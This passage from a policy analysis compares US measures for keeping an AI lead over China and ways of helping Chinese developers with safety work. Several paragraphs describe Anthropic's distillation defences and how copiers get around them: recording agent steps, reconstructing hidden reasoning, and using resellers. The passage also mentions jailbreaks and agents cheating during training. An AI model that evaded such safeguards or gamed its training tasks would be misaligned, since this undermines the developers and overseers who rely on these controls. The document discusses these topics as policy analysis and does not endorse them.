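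Chinese developers may also discount the flaws Americans find in their models. When CAISI reports that a common jailbreak works on a Chinese model, the developer can treat the finding as a bug report or as propaganda. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so the developer can easily suspect its motives. If the developer dismisses the report, the weakness remains in the next model.

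Finally, American hostility could make visits, joint papers and private conversations politically awkward, and Chinese researchers who take safety ideas from METR and other foreign organisations would then hear less from them. This loss of contact would matter most after an accident. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, says in the Trivium China Podcast that a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models. But she thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

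Liu's post suggests another effect, on people who have no doubt that AI is powerful. He thinks it is too powerful for any American company to have a monopoly, and he sees open release as the remedy. Someone with this view would think that publishing a model's weights is responsible and that withholding them helps Anthropic. But safeguards are easiest to remove from openly released models. Schaefer says open-weight models have become a geopolitical position for China, with about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now built on Chinese ones, so the government has its own reason to encourage open release.

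All of these effects depend on how much influence foreign safety research already had. Channing Lee, of the American think tank that published *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes a small group of Chinese officials and academics concerned with frontier risks, with far less authority than the security and industry ministries. Lee says Chinese developers worry more about breaking rules on political content, because that can threaten their business. Safety staff who had little influence before September had little to lose, so distrust may do more to stop safety work from growing than to reduce what exists.

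Chinese developers also have their own reasons to worry about AI safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu found their agents cheating during training and recognized the problem without Anthropic pointing it out. In 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said publicly that he viewed AI's possible effects on society negatively, according to Gizmodo.

### Risks that Beijing accepts

Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the dangers of AI seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. This explains why officials could denounce American warnings and issue their own in the same week. In her view, the angry replies to Amodei look dismissive and distract from how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning.

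Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most striking official warning that weekend. His article in a magazine run by the CAC lists six categories of AI risk, including disinformation, espionage and cyberattacks. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new hacking dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted China to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that he had coordinated the timing.

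Chen is at least as suspicious of the United States as Global Times is. He accused "certain countries" of using national security as a pretext for blacklists, technology controls and closed-source AI. But his distrust made him more worried about AI, because he sees a hostile country holding a powerful technology. This counts against the simple version of the distrust route, in which American hostility leads Chinese officials to dismiss the risks.

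The article is much weaker evidence that Chinese developers will do more of the safety work that people abroad care about. Most of the dangers Chen describes are ways foreigners might use AI against China, such as faking a video of a senior leader to cause unrest. His remedies are stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. A company could satisfy all of these without checking whether its own model can help a terrorist.

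The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control. Its newest edition came out on 14 September, the day Guo attacked "fear-mongering". The standards committee must have drafted most of the text before Amodei's essay, so the release date shows only that the quarrel did not stop publication. China Media Project warns against reading such documents as proof that Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark read them that way when he wrote that China cares about the same safety risks.

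Official contacts also continued. China launched its AI safety association in February 2025, just after the United States had tightened its chip controls twice. Singer and colleagues saw the launch as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside its usual forum, the United Nations. In September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

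Distrust could still limit what such contacts achieve. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. Chinese officials might, for example, discuss accidents but refuse to let Americans test an unreleased model, for fear of revealing its weaknesses or methods.

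American hostility is not the only thing that could lead Beijing to relax its rules on AI safety. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that since 2017 Chinese AI policy has moved between control and growth as leaders' view of China's technological and economic position has changed. The size of the American lead affects that view even when relations are friendly.

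### What companies have done since September

In the month around Amodei's essay, Chinese developers released 16 models, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* presents this as a sign that they have little interest in pacing. That is probably true, but the number of releases doesn't show how well the companies tested the models. A model takes months to build, so work on most or all of these began before the essay appeared. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep going. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

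The clearest evidence against the idea that American hostility makes Chinese developers distrust safety work comes from Moonshot. In October it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it had reason to resent Anthropic's accusations against it. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages around the time of the dispute. Distrust may still have had an effect, since both companies might have done more in a friendlier climate, but neither seems to now regard safety as an American trick.

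DeepSeek is harder to judge. Liu's post shows what one of its researchers believes, but the company has not commented on the post, which could mean agreement, indifference or caution. Outsiders also would not notice if DeepSeek cut safety tests that it does not publish.

No one has yet shown that Chinese developers' safety work has changed in either direction, and less than three months is a short time for a change to appear. A loss of contact with foreign researchers should be the easiest effect to detect. Zhipu is the company to watch because it has cooperated with foreign safety initiatives more than Alibaba or DeepSeek have. If it stops answering foreign researchers but still publishes its own safety tests in Chinese, distrust will have ended the contact but not the safety work. If the tests stop too, the cause could be either distrust or the limits on chip rental that began in November.

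## Ways of keeping the lead, compared by the pressure they create

Global Times attacked Amodei's whole plan, from the chip ban to the protection of American model weights, but these measures put different kinds of pressure on Chinese developers. A chip ban takes away compute that a company could have used to test its models, while better security at Anthropic doesn't take away anything the company owns. A comparison of the measures should cover how each one works, how many months of lead it may protect, whether it acts through shortage, catch-up pressure or distrust, and what other drawbacks it has.

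IFP calculates that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds roughly 3.25 months to the lead. This figure is better for ranking measures that change compute than for predicting the gap.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

Limits on chips reduce the compute Chinese developers have now, and limits on chipmaking tools reduce what Chinese factories can supply later. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to both is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips are about four times as powerful as China's best and are probably made in a hundred times the quantity.

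Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post written before Washington allowed sales of the H200, gives IFP's projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. The last column converts them into months at 3.25 per doubling:

| Scenario | American compute added for each unit China adds | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 | 16 months |
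| Controls with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 11 months |
| Open sales of advanced chips | About 2 | 3 months |

Open sales would therefore shorten the lead by more than seven months. The loss would build up over several years, because the projections cover only the chips added in one year, not those each country already has. But most of the H200s that Washington approved stayed outside mainland China, so the lead did not shrink the way the last row suggests.

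These limits put pressure on Chinese developers mainly through shortages. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said their sector lacked the resources to rival the American giants. The limits also feed distrust because, of all American measures, they are the most visible sign that Washington wants China to stay behind.

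Chhabra thinks that relaxing the limits would be as big a mistake as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He argues that Beijing would use American chips until its own were good enough, then push American suppliers out, as he says it did in telecommunications. That is a good argument against open sales, but not every relaxation would cost the United States its lead. Another 10,000 H100s would add 1% to the million or so that Chinese companies can use abroad, and would shorten the lead by less than two days. The United States can also cut off a Chinese company's access to rented chips, but it can't take back chips the company has bought.

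The opposite objection is that the controls speed up China's chip industry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers now have reason to work harder for a fully self-reliant supply chain. Chinese companies also appear to be adapting. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reports Zhipu's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size.

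Astral Codex Ten replies that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells, and would use American chips while developing its own. Later events support this, as Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the H200 when it could have had both. But the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have, such as Tencent.

Whether those suppliers can deliver depends on the chipmaking tools they can get. If Washington restricted chip exports but allowed tool exports, it would create demand for Chinese chips and help China meet that demand. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

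### Smuggled and rented chips

Enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably without a new ban. In the projections above, stopping smuggling adds about five months. Astral Codex Ten reports that BIS gets about $50 million a year for enforcement, which experts consider too little.

Unlike a ban on sales, rental limits remove compute that Chinese companies are already using. They cause the sharpest shortage of any current measure, though companies can still test finished models on chips inside China. Data-centre owners elsewhere in Asia bear much of the cost, since the region now has more capacity than it can rent out, according to Tom's Hardware.

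Better enforcement could also increase distrust if it relies on tracking devices, which the Chip Security Act would require. Chinese regulators have already raised security concerns about the H20, and a chip that reports its location to an American company would make them more suspicious. If two governments later agreed to slow AI down, they would need some way to check where the chips were, and the same devices could provide it.

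### Guarding American models instead of denying chips

A chip ban limits everything a Chinese developer can do, including its safety work, while guarding American models limits only what it can copy. Guarding the models makes following them closely slower and more expensive, but the developer keeps all of its chips.

The formula that Jensen and colleagues use shows why ending copying could matter. Suppose that a Chinese company spends 10 units of compute on safety and 90 on performance, and that copying makes its model perform as if it had spent 360 on performance, which matches the estimate that distillation is worth four times the chips. With alpha and beta at 0.5 and theta at 1, ending the copying doubles the odds of a safe outcome, because the model becomes weaker and the safety work stays the same. The company might move compute from safety to performance to make up for the loss, but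 the odds would be worse than with copying only if it cut safety to fewer than 2.7 units. If a chip control instead cut the company's total compute to 40 units, and the company spent 2 of them on safety, the odds would fall by 31%.

The calculation slightly overstates the value of the defences, since copying may be worth much less than having four times as many chips. Guarding models also adds pressure. A developer that can no longer copy falls further behind and needs more compute for the work that copying used to save, so its chips seem scarcer even though it has as many as before.

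### What the distillation defences have achieved

The main target of a distillation campaign is the model's reasoning, the text it writes on the way to an answer. This shows how the model breaks down a problem or corrects a mistake, so it is richer training material than the answer alone. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report, describes how Anthropic protects it:

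1. Anthropic limits where the reasoning can travel. Its older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.
2. Two classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a particular kind of request, block attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning.
3. Anthropic compares wording, timing and payment details across accounts to find networks that work together, and sometimes bans them within two hours.

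Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic puts false alarms at less than 0.1% and considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. OpenAI instead measured how often testers could recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

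Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic's cover only its own platform. KultureGeek points out that distillers may have gone to other providers, as Moonshot reportedly has. Less data may also be enough for distillation. If the 180 million messages that Anthropic counted in earlier campaigns fell by 99%, 1.8 million would remain, more than twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to distill its own small model.

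ChinaTalk raises a more basic doubt about hiding the reasoning. Doing so works well when the rest of the output is a single number, as in a mathematics problem. But when Claude writes software, the developer's own computer carries out most of its actions, so Claude has to show which files it edits and which tests it runs. A copier can record those steps, run the code to check whether they worked, and train on the ones that did. Agentic coding is also what Chinese companies have copied most. It accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, and Alibaba's later campaign of 151 million exchanges concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

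Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

The defences against copying probably protect some of the one to seven months of the lead that copying would otherwise erase, but nobody can yet say how much. The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which sources blamed partly on the defences, is better evidence of their effect than a count of blocked messages, though the new rental limits may be prolonging the delay.

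Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but legitimate customers also pay when the filter stops them by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic. Defences against distillation cause less distrust than a chip ban because companies everywhere protect their products, and ByteDance told its staff to stop distilling. Public accusations against named Chinese companies add to the resentment, but Anthropic could block accounts without making them.

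### Model weights and research secrets

Stealing a model's weights would save a Chinese company the whole cost of training it. The company would still need chips to run the model and build on it, but the American lead would disappear for a time. Protecting weights therefore doesn't lengthen the lead in an ordinary year, but it could save all seven months of it by preventing a theft.

It also puts less pressure on Chinese developers than any other measure, because it does not take away their chips or put them further behind.

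This protection takes American companies time. Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Safety rules can encourage the same work. California's SB 53 asks large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, and Astral Codex Ten observes that measures to stop a model from escaping also protect against spies.

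Research secrets are harder to keep because people carry them in their heads. ChinaTalk lists blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways ideas reach Chinese companies. A company that imposed strict secrecy could drive away researchers of Chinese origin, many of whom stay in the United States, and might stop publishing safety results that Chinese developers could use.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that American companies should keep particular breakthroughs private but could publish general measurements of AI progress without affecting the lead. Frontier companies in both countries, they argue, probably know most of these measurements already.

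### Limits on who may use American models

American companies can also refuse Chinese customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from its services if they are majority-owned by organisations based in China or other restricted places. Such a ban supports the defences against distillation by forcing copiers to hide behind resellers, but it adds little to the lead by itself.

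The US government went much further in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday as the most powerful public model in the world, and by Friday it was offline. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reconstructs what happened with Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations:

1. Someone found a jailbreak that apparently worried Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration.
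2. BIS sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow.
3. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, because American law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as exporting it.
4. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the model off for everybody.

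Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order also covered a second Anthropic model. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. McGuire guessed that some of Anthropic's foreign staff lost access too. By the autumn Anthropic was selling newer models in the same line.

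It is hard to see how the order helped the United States keep its lead. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, so most of the people who lost access were Americans or allies. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the model while loopholes let China obtain the chips needed to make such models. The order did not restrict Chinese compute, and it put little pressure on Chinese developers except through distrust. But it showed every foreign customer that Washington could cut off an American model in a day.

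That gives other countries a reason to prefer models they can keep. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge, and Chinese companies now lead in these. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American test in which Kimi K3 broke through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The weaker model may still be good enough for a hospital or bank that has lost its American supplier. A limit meant to protect the United States could win customers for Chinese developers and spread models with weaker safeguards.

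### American data centres and named Chinese firms

Building data centres faster extends the lead without denying China anything. If American compute doubled while China's stayed the same, the lead would grow by about 3.25 months. The United States has the chips and the money, but electricity is a bottleneck. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and has at least twice the capacity it needs, according to Chhabra. American regional grids typically keep a margin of 15%.

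This route creates no shortage in China and gives Beijing little to resent, so the only pressure left on Chinese developers is to catch up. But it relies on speed to keep the lead, which is why Amodei preferred export controls. Households near the data centres may also pay more for electricity unless companies pay for the new supply.

Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List adds little to the lead, because the chip rules already cover all of China, and mainly adds insult. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, despite the company's cooperation with foreign safety initiatives. That listing fails one of Fist and colleagues' tests for a good policy, which is that it should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries.

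Listing individual companies has one advantage over a rule for a whole country, because Washington can take a company off the list. If companies knew what conduct would get them listed or removed, and that conduct included safety testing, the list could give them a reason to do more testing. But the United States has listed companies on military and security grounds, so a developer can't stay off the list or get off it by testing its models.

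### Delaying American releases

The measures so far all try to lengthen the lead. One argument in ChinaTalk is that American companies could use the lead to hold finished models back for testing without losing ground, because Chinese developers would have less to copy in the meantime. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new American models to learn from.

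A rough model shows how this would work. It assumes that Chinese developers would be 13 months behind by themselves, and that copying closes half the distance between that position and the newest American model on sale:

1. With no delay, copying closes 6.5 of the 13 months and leaves a lead of 6.5.
2. With a delay of six months, the newest American model on sale is only seven months ahead of where Chinese developers would be by themselves.
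3. Copying closes half of those seven months, so the lead of the best American model, still unreleased, grows to 9.5 months.
4. Customers see a smaller lead. The American models they can buy are six months old, so the best Chinese model is only 3.5 months behind them.

Changing the value of copying changes both leads. Each case below starts from 6.5 months, with no delay, and then applies a six-month delay:

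| What copying does for Chinese developers | Lead of unreleased American models | Lead of American models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Closes half the distance | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Keeps them a fixed time behind the newest release | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

The companies' internal lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases, because a company that delays a release can keep developing its models. But the lead that customers and politicians can see shrinks unless Chinese developers depend almost entirely on copying. A few more headlines like the one in Axios about Kimi K3 could end a policy of delay, however capable the unreleased models were.

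The argument has other weak points. A delay works only if every leading American company observes it, since Chinese developers can copy whichever model is on sale. A delay also matters less as distillation defences improve, because a company that can't copy American models loses nothing when releases slow down. Holding a model back longer gives spies more time to steal its weights. Software developers who want to repair their systems would also wait longer for the best tools, unless companies gave them early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

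American companies would also lose sales, which pay for their next models. ChinaTalk expects a loss but doubts that all the revenue would go to Chinese developers. The effect on the pressure to catch up is uncertain. A company that seems to be 3.5 months behind might feel it has time for another month of tests, or it might rush to take first place while it can.

### The 60-to-90-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would also slow development. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limits, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones.

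On the same rough assumptions as before, each month of lost American development shortens the lead by half a month, because Chinese developers gain a month through their own work but have a month less of American progress to copy. A two- to three-month wait that stopped all development would therefore shorten the lead by one to one and a half months, or by the full two to three if copying were worthless. The actual loss should be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, the company loses 12 to 18 days of progress. A company would lose time again with each much stronger model, and the loss would grow as AI did more of the research.

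If the company sells the model during the wait, a Chinese developer with access through a reseller could use it for AI research while the company's own researchers could not. Delaying the release by the same 60 to 90 days would prevent this.

Amodei combines the wait with pressure on China. According to InfoCom, he calls for blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking tools, ending remote access from China to data centres, protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, and acting more forcefully against distillation. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* identifies the three bills Amodei supports as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

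The 90-day wait doesn't require that pressure, because a seven-month lead can cover it without new controls, even if copying is worthless and all development stops. The case for pressing China harder therefore depends on Amodei's larger aim of gaining an extra year or two for alignment research.

Ordinary safety rules reduce the lead even less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of a training run, which would shorten the lead by about three days at most. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes no sense because a lead in AI disappears within months, and cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese benchmark scores from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Epoch AI's later measurements don't show a steady collapse, but the paper's conclusion about safeguards still holds because they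 reduce the lead so little.

Anthropic has started with a weaker speed limit of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either this wait or the six-week delay to the next training run, and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. The objection is stronger for China, because officials there already suspect Amodei's motives and have no reason to believe in a delay they can't check.

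### Sudden limits and stable ones

Lasting, predictable rules should do less harm to safety work than sudden ones. Suppose a Chinese company uses 60 units of compute for training, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. If it loses 10 units overnight, in the middle of a training run and with subscribers to serve, the easiest way to cover the loss is to drop all its safety work. With six months' notice, it could have planned a smaller model instead.

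The United States has rarely given that kind of warning, as it showed when it banned the H20 and then quickly released it. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration's approach was reactive and fairly chaotic. Shortly before the Fable order, it closed a loophole for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies with an emergency notice on a Sunday. He wants a published framework that sets out what companies may do and stays in place for some time, though he concedes that the Biden administration also had to keep changing its rules.

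Announcing a ban on chip sales six months ahead would give up some of the lead, because companies would stockpile chips before it took effect. Astral Codex Ten says that Chinese developers trained their well-known models largely on American chips they bought before the controls or smuggled in afterwards. Rented chips can't be stockpiled, so advance warning of limits on renting them would give up much less of the lead.

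The November 2026 rental rule gave existing suppliers 90 days to get permission, but Moonshot reportedly dropped its Indonesian lease within days. A grace period does little for a company that expects permission to be refused, and clear licence conditions would probably help it more.

Nobody has measured whether stable limits on chip exports preserve more safety work than changing ones. Chinese research on frontier safety grew after the United States suddenly tightened its limits in October 2023, which is a reason not to expect a large difference. The stronger argument for stable limits is that they create less distrust. Each reversal gives Beijing another reason not to rely on American chips, and a rule with a fixed threshold is harder to portray as an improvised attack on China's progress than a restriction imposed by letter.

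### The measures side by side

| Measure | How it works | Lead it may protect | Main route of pressure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Reduce compute for all uses | Over 7 months, compared with open sales | Shortage, distrust | Lost sales, and more customers for Chinese chipmakers |
| Limits on chipmaking tools | Hold back Chinese chip factories | Little now, more in later years | Later shortage, distrust | Lost sales for toolmakers in allied countries |
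| Action on smuggling | Inspects and tracks exported chips | Up to about 5 months | Shortage | A larger enforcement budget |
| Limits on rented chips | Remove compute abroad | Not known, but Moonshot may need 6 more months per flagship | Sudden shortage | Empty data centres in Asia |
| Distillation defences | Hide reasoning and ban accounts | Part of the 1 to 7 months that copying recovers | Catch-up pressure | Lost revenue and blocked customers |
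| Protection of weights and secrets | Prevents theft | Up to the whole lead after a theft | Very little | Delays and less open research |
| Limits on foreign access | Require licences or refuse customers | Very little | Distrust | Allies turn to Chinese open-weight models |
| Faster American data centres | Add American compute | About 3 months per doubling | Catch-up pressure | Electricity, and faster AI development |
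| Sanctions on named firms | Bar companies from American goods | Very little | Distrust | May punish the more careful companies |
| Six-month delay to American releases | Leaves less to copy | 0 to 6 months, but hidden from customers | Uncertain | Lost sales and a smaller visible lead |

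## Helping Chinese developers with safety without passing on capability

Most ways of keeping the American lead either take something from Chinese developers or leave them as they are. The United States could also help them, by making safety work cheaper or by rewarding the companies that do it. That help could also make Chinese models more capable and shorten the lead. For example, a method that stops an agent from cheating on its tasks also makes the agent easier to sell, while a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release does not improve the model.

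Making safety work cheaper does little good if a company doesn't want to do it. If a thorough set of tests for one danger takes about 6,700 chip-hours, as estimated earlier, twenty sets would cost about $270,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Any company that can train a frontier model can afford that. Developers that skip these tests probably lack incentive more than money, so rewarding them for testing should achieve more than subsidizing the tests.

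### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety work could backfire. It could advance the capabilities of AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

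The researchers then assess four kinds of work. They judge two of them easier to share:

- **Verification** means checking a claim that one side has already made, such as how much compute a training run used. The check need not teach either side anything about building AI.
- **Protocols** are written procedures, for example for reporting accidents. They mostly record what both sides already know.

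Infrastructure, such as computing power and research software, is harder to share because it is useful for almost any AI research. Evaluations are also harder to share because some depend on secrets. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon requires some knowledge of how to make one.

Bucknall and colleagues don't assess the risk of sharing alignment research, but one of their examples shows that such research can also improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and more useful. The risk therefore has to be judged one method at a time.

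### Evaluation methods and safeguards

The same distinctions apply within each kind of help:

| What the United States could share | Use for safety | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures and danger thresholds | Show which results should delay a release | Almost none |
| Software for running tests | Saves engineers' time | Runs ordinary benchmarks too, though good software is already public |
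| Questions about pathogens and weapons | Measure whether a model gives dangerous help | Reveal what weapons experts consider important |
| Hacking tasks for agents | Measure the ability to attack computers | Train a better hacker |
| Lists of material to leave out of training | Keep dangerous skills out of open weights | Lead readers to the dangerous material |
| Methods against reward hacking | Make agents do what people intended | Make agents more reliable products |

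Sharing hacking tasks poses the greatest risk to the US lead. Developers can also use any task that a computer can score to train a model, because the model can attempt it thousands of times and learn from the scores. If CAISI handed over the ten Chrome tasks it used on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, it would be giving Chinese developers ten exercises for training models to attack browsers. It could instead publish the procedure, describe the kinds of task, keep the tasks private and offer to run them.

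Whether to share alignment methods is harder to decide. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on keeping models under control. It thinks American companies might gain from publishing even if Chinese companies did not publish, because Chinese open-weight models that used the research would be safer for everyone. It wants American companies to guard their other technology.

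The formula that Jensen and colleagues use shows how much capability a published method can add before this argument fails. Suppose a method is worth as much to a Chinese company as doubling its safety compute. With alpha at 0.5, the company's odds of a safe outcome rise by 41%. If the method also improves the model's performance, a 41% rise in performance cancels the gain if theta is 1, and a 19% rise cancels it if theta is 2. With beta at 0.5, those improvements equal one doubling of compute and half a doubling, or about 3.3 and 1.6 months of lead. A method could therefore make a Chinese model safer and still shorten the United States' lead by a month, so anyone deciding whether to publish it has to judge which matters more.

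Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids this conflict. When Moonshot filtered out hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model became worse at hacking, the skill that had worried people. Better filtering methods would help other companies do the same while losing less ordinary coding ability. This safeguard also still works after a model is openly released. But the developer gives up some performance, so it needs something in return.

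### Using American models as testers

A strong model can help test another model's safety by trying thousands of jailbreaks or by flagging suspicious steps in long records of an agent's work. Chinese developers can't openly use Anthropic's models for this because Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership.

Access would also give them material for distillation, but the amount depends on what the American model returns. Twenty sets of tests, each with ten tasks run 100 times, would produce 20,000 records. If the model returned only a short score for each, the developer would receive 20,000 scores and no reasoning. By comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 full examples to distill a small model.

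Scores alone can still help a developer improve its model, because it could submit the model's answers and use the scores as rewards in training. The American company would have to limit submissions and accept only complete test records. A third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could run the tests so that the developer never has direct access to the American model.

Chinese developers might refuse even on these terms. Records of an unreleased agent's work would reveal a good deal to an American competitor about how they trained it. American testers can download open-weight models after release without anyone's permission, so special access is most useful before release, when companies guard their models most closely.

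### Compute reserved for safety research

A government or foundation could also pay for chips that Chinese researchers may use only for safety work. The safest place for the chips would be a data centre outside China, whose owner could see who was using them and end the lease. A cluster small enough to stay below the threshold in the American rental limits would be enough for testing.

It is fairly easy to restrict chips to safety testing. The researchers load a finished model, and the data centre runs an agreed list of tests and releases only the scores and some examples of failures. Alignment research is much harder to separate from capability work because it involves training many variants of a model, and the same chips and code could train a more capable one. The operator could limit the length of each run or allow only models a year behind the frontier, but it couldn't tell from the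 chips' activity whether a reward was teaching a model to be honest or to write better software.

Even if donated chips could be used only for safety, they might free a company's own chips for performance work. Suppose a company spends 90 units of compute on performance and 10 on safety, then receives 5 more for safety. If it moves 5 of its own units from safety to performance, its safety compute stays at 10 and its performance compute rises to 95. If each doubling of performance compute is worth 3.25 months, the gift would shorten the US lead by only about eight days, but it would add nothing to safety.

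A company that receives compute reserved for safety can move its own chips to other work, but only chips it was already using for safety. If it had been using 1 unit for safety instead of 10, at least 4 of the 5 donated units would add to its total safety compute. Reserved compute therefore does the most good when the company uses it for tests it has never run. The donor would need to know what safety work the company did before, which Chinese developers seldom disclose.

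Donors could instead give the compute to universities, which have less commercial work to subsidise. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Carnegie Endowment cites as an example of China's growing investment in AI safety, is a less clear choice because it also builds its own models.

The proposal's main weakness is that the uses that are easy to guard already need few chips, while alignment research, which does need more, is hard to guard. It is still much better than giving Chinese companies chips in return for promises about safety, because a lender, unlike a seller, can end the arrangement if the company breaks its promise. The Carnegie Endowment says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024.

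### Tests before American clouds host a model

Access to customers is a stronger reward than free compute. American companies spend heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and Moonshot shares revenue with American cloud companies that run Kimi K3. But according to the Center for American Progress, the US government's non-public framework for reviewing frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models. American developers therefore face more checks in the US market than Chinese developers do.

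The United States could make testing a condition of hosting. No such rule exists, but one could work like this:

1. A developer gives an approved tester its finished model several weeks before publishing the weights.
2. The tester runs the same tests for hacking, biology and control of agents on every powerful open-weight model, including those from Nvidia and Meta.
3. American clouds may offer a tested model from the day of its release. If the developer skipped the tests, clouds have to wait, perhaps 60 days, while the tester examines the public weights.
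4. If a model does badly, the clouds add filters or decline to host it.

Companies that test early would reach American customers two months before companies that don't. A start-up under pressure to catch up would therefore no longer get its model to those customers sooner by skipping the tests. The rule would pass on very little capability, because developers would receive the results but not the tests. It also wouldn't give Chinese developers a new source of revenue, since they already earn money from these clouds.

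A hosting rule can't stop people from downloading the weights and running them elsewhere. It would work best on businesses that want a reliable service and least well on criminals, who can rent a few chips or use a foreign host. Its main value would be getting developers to test before release, when they can still change the model or keep it private.

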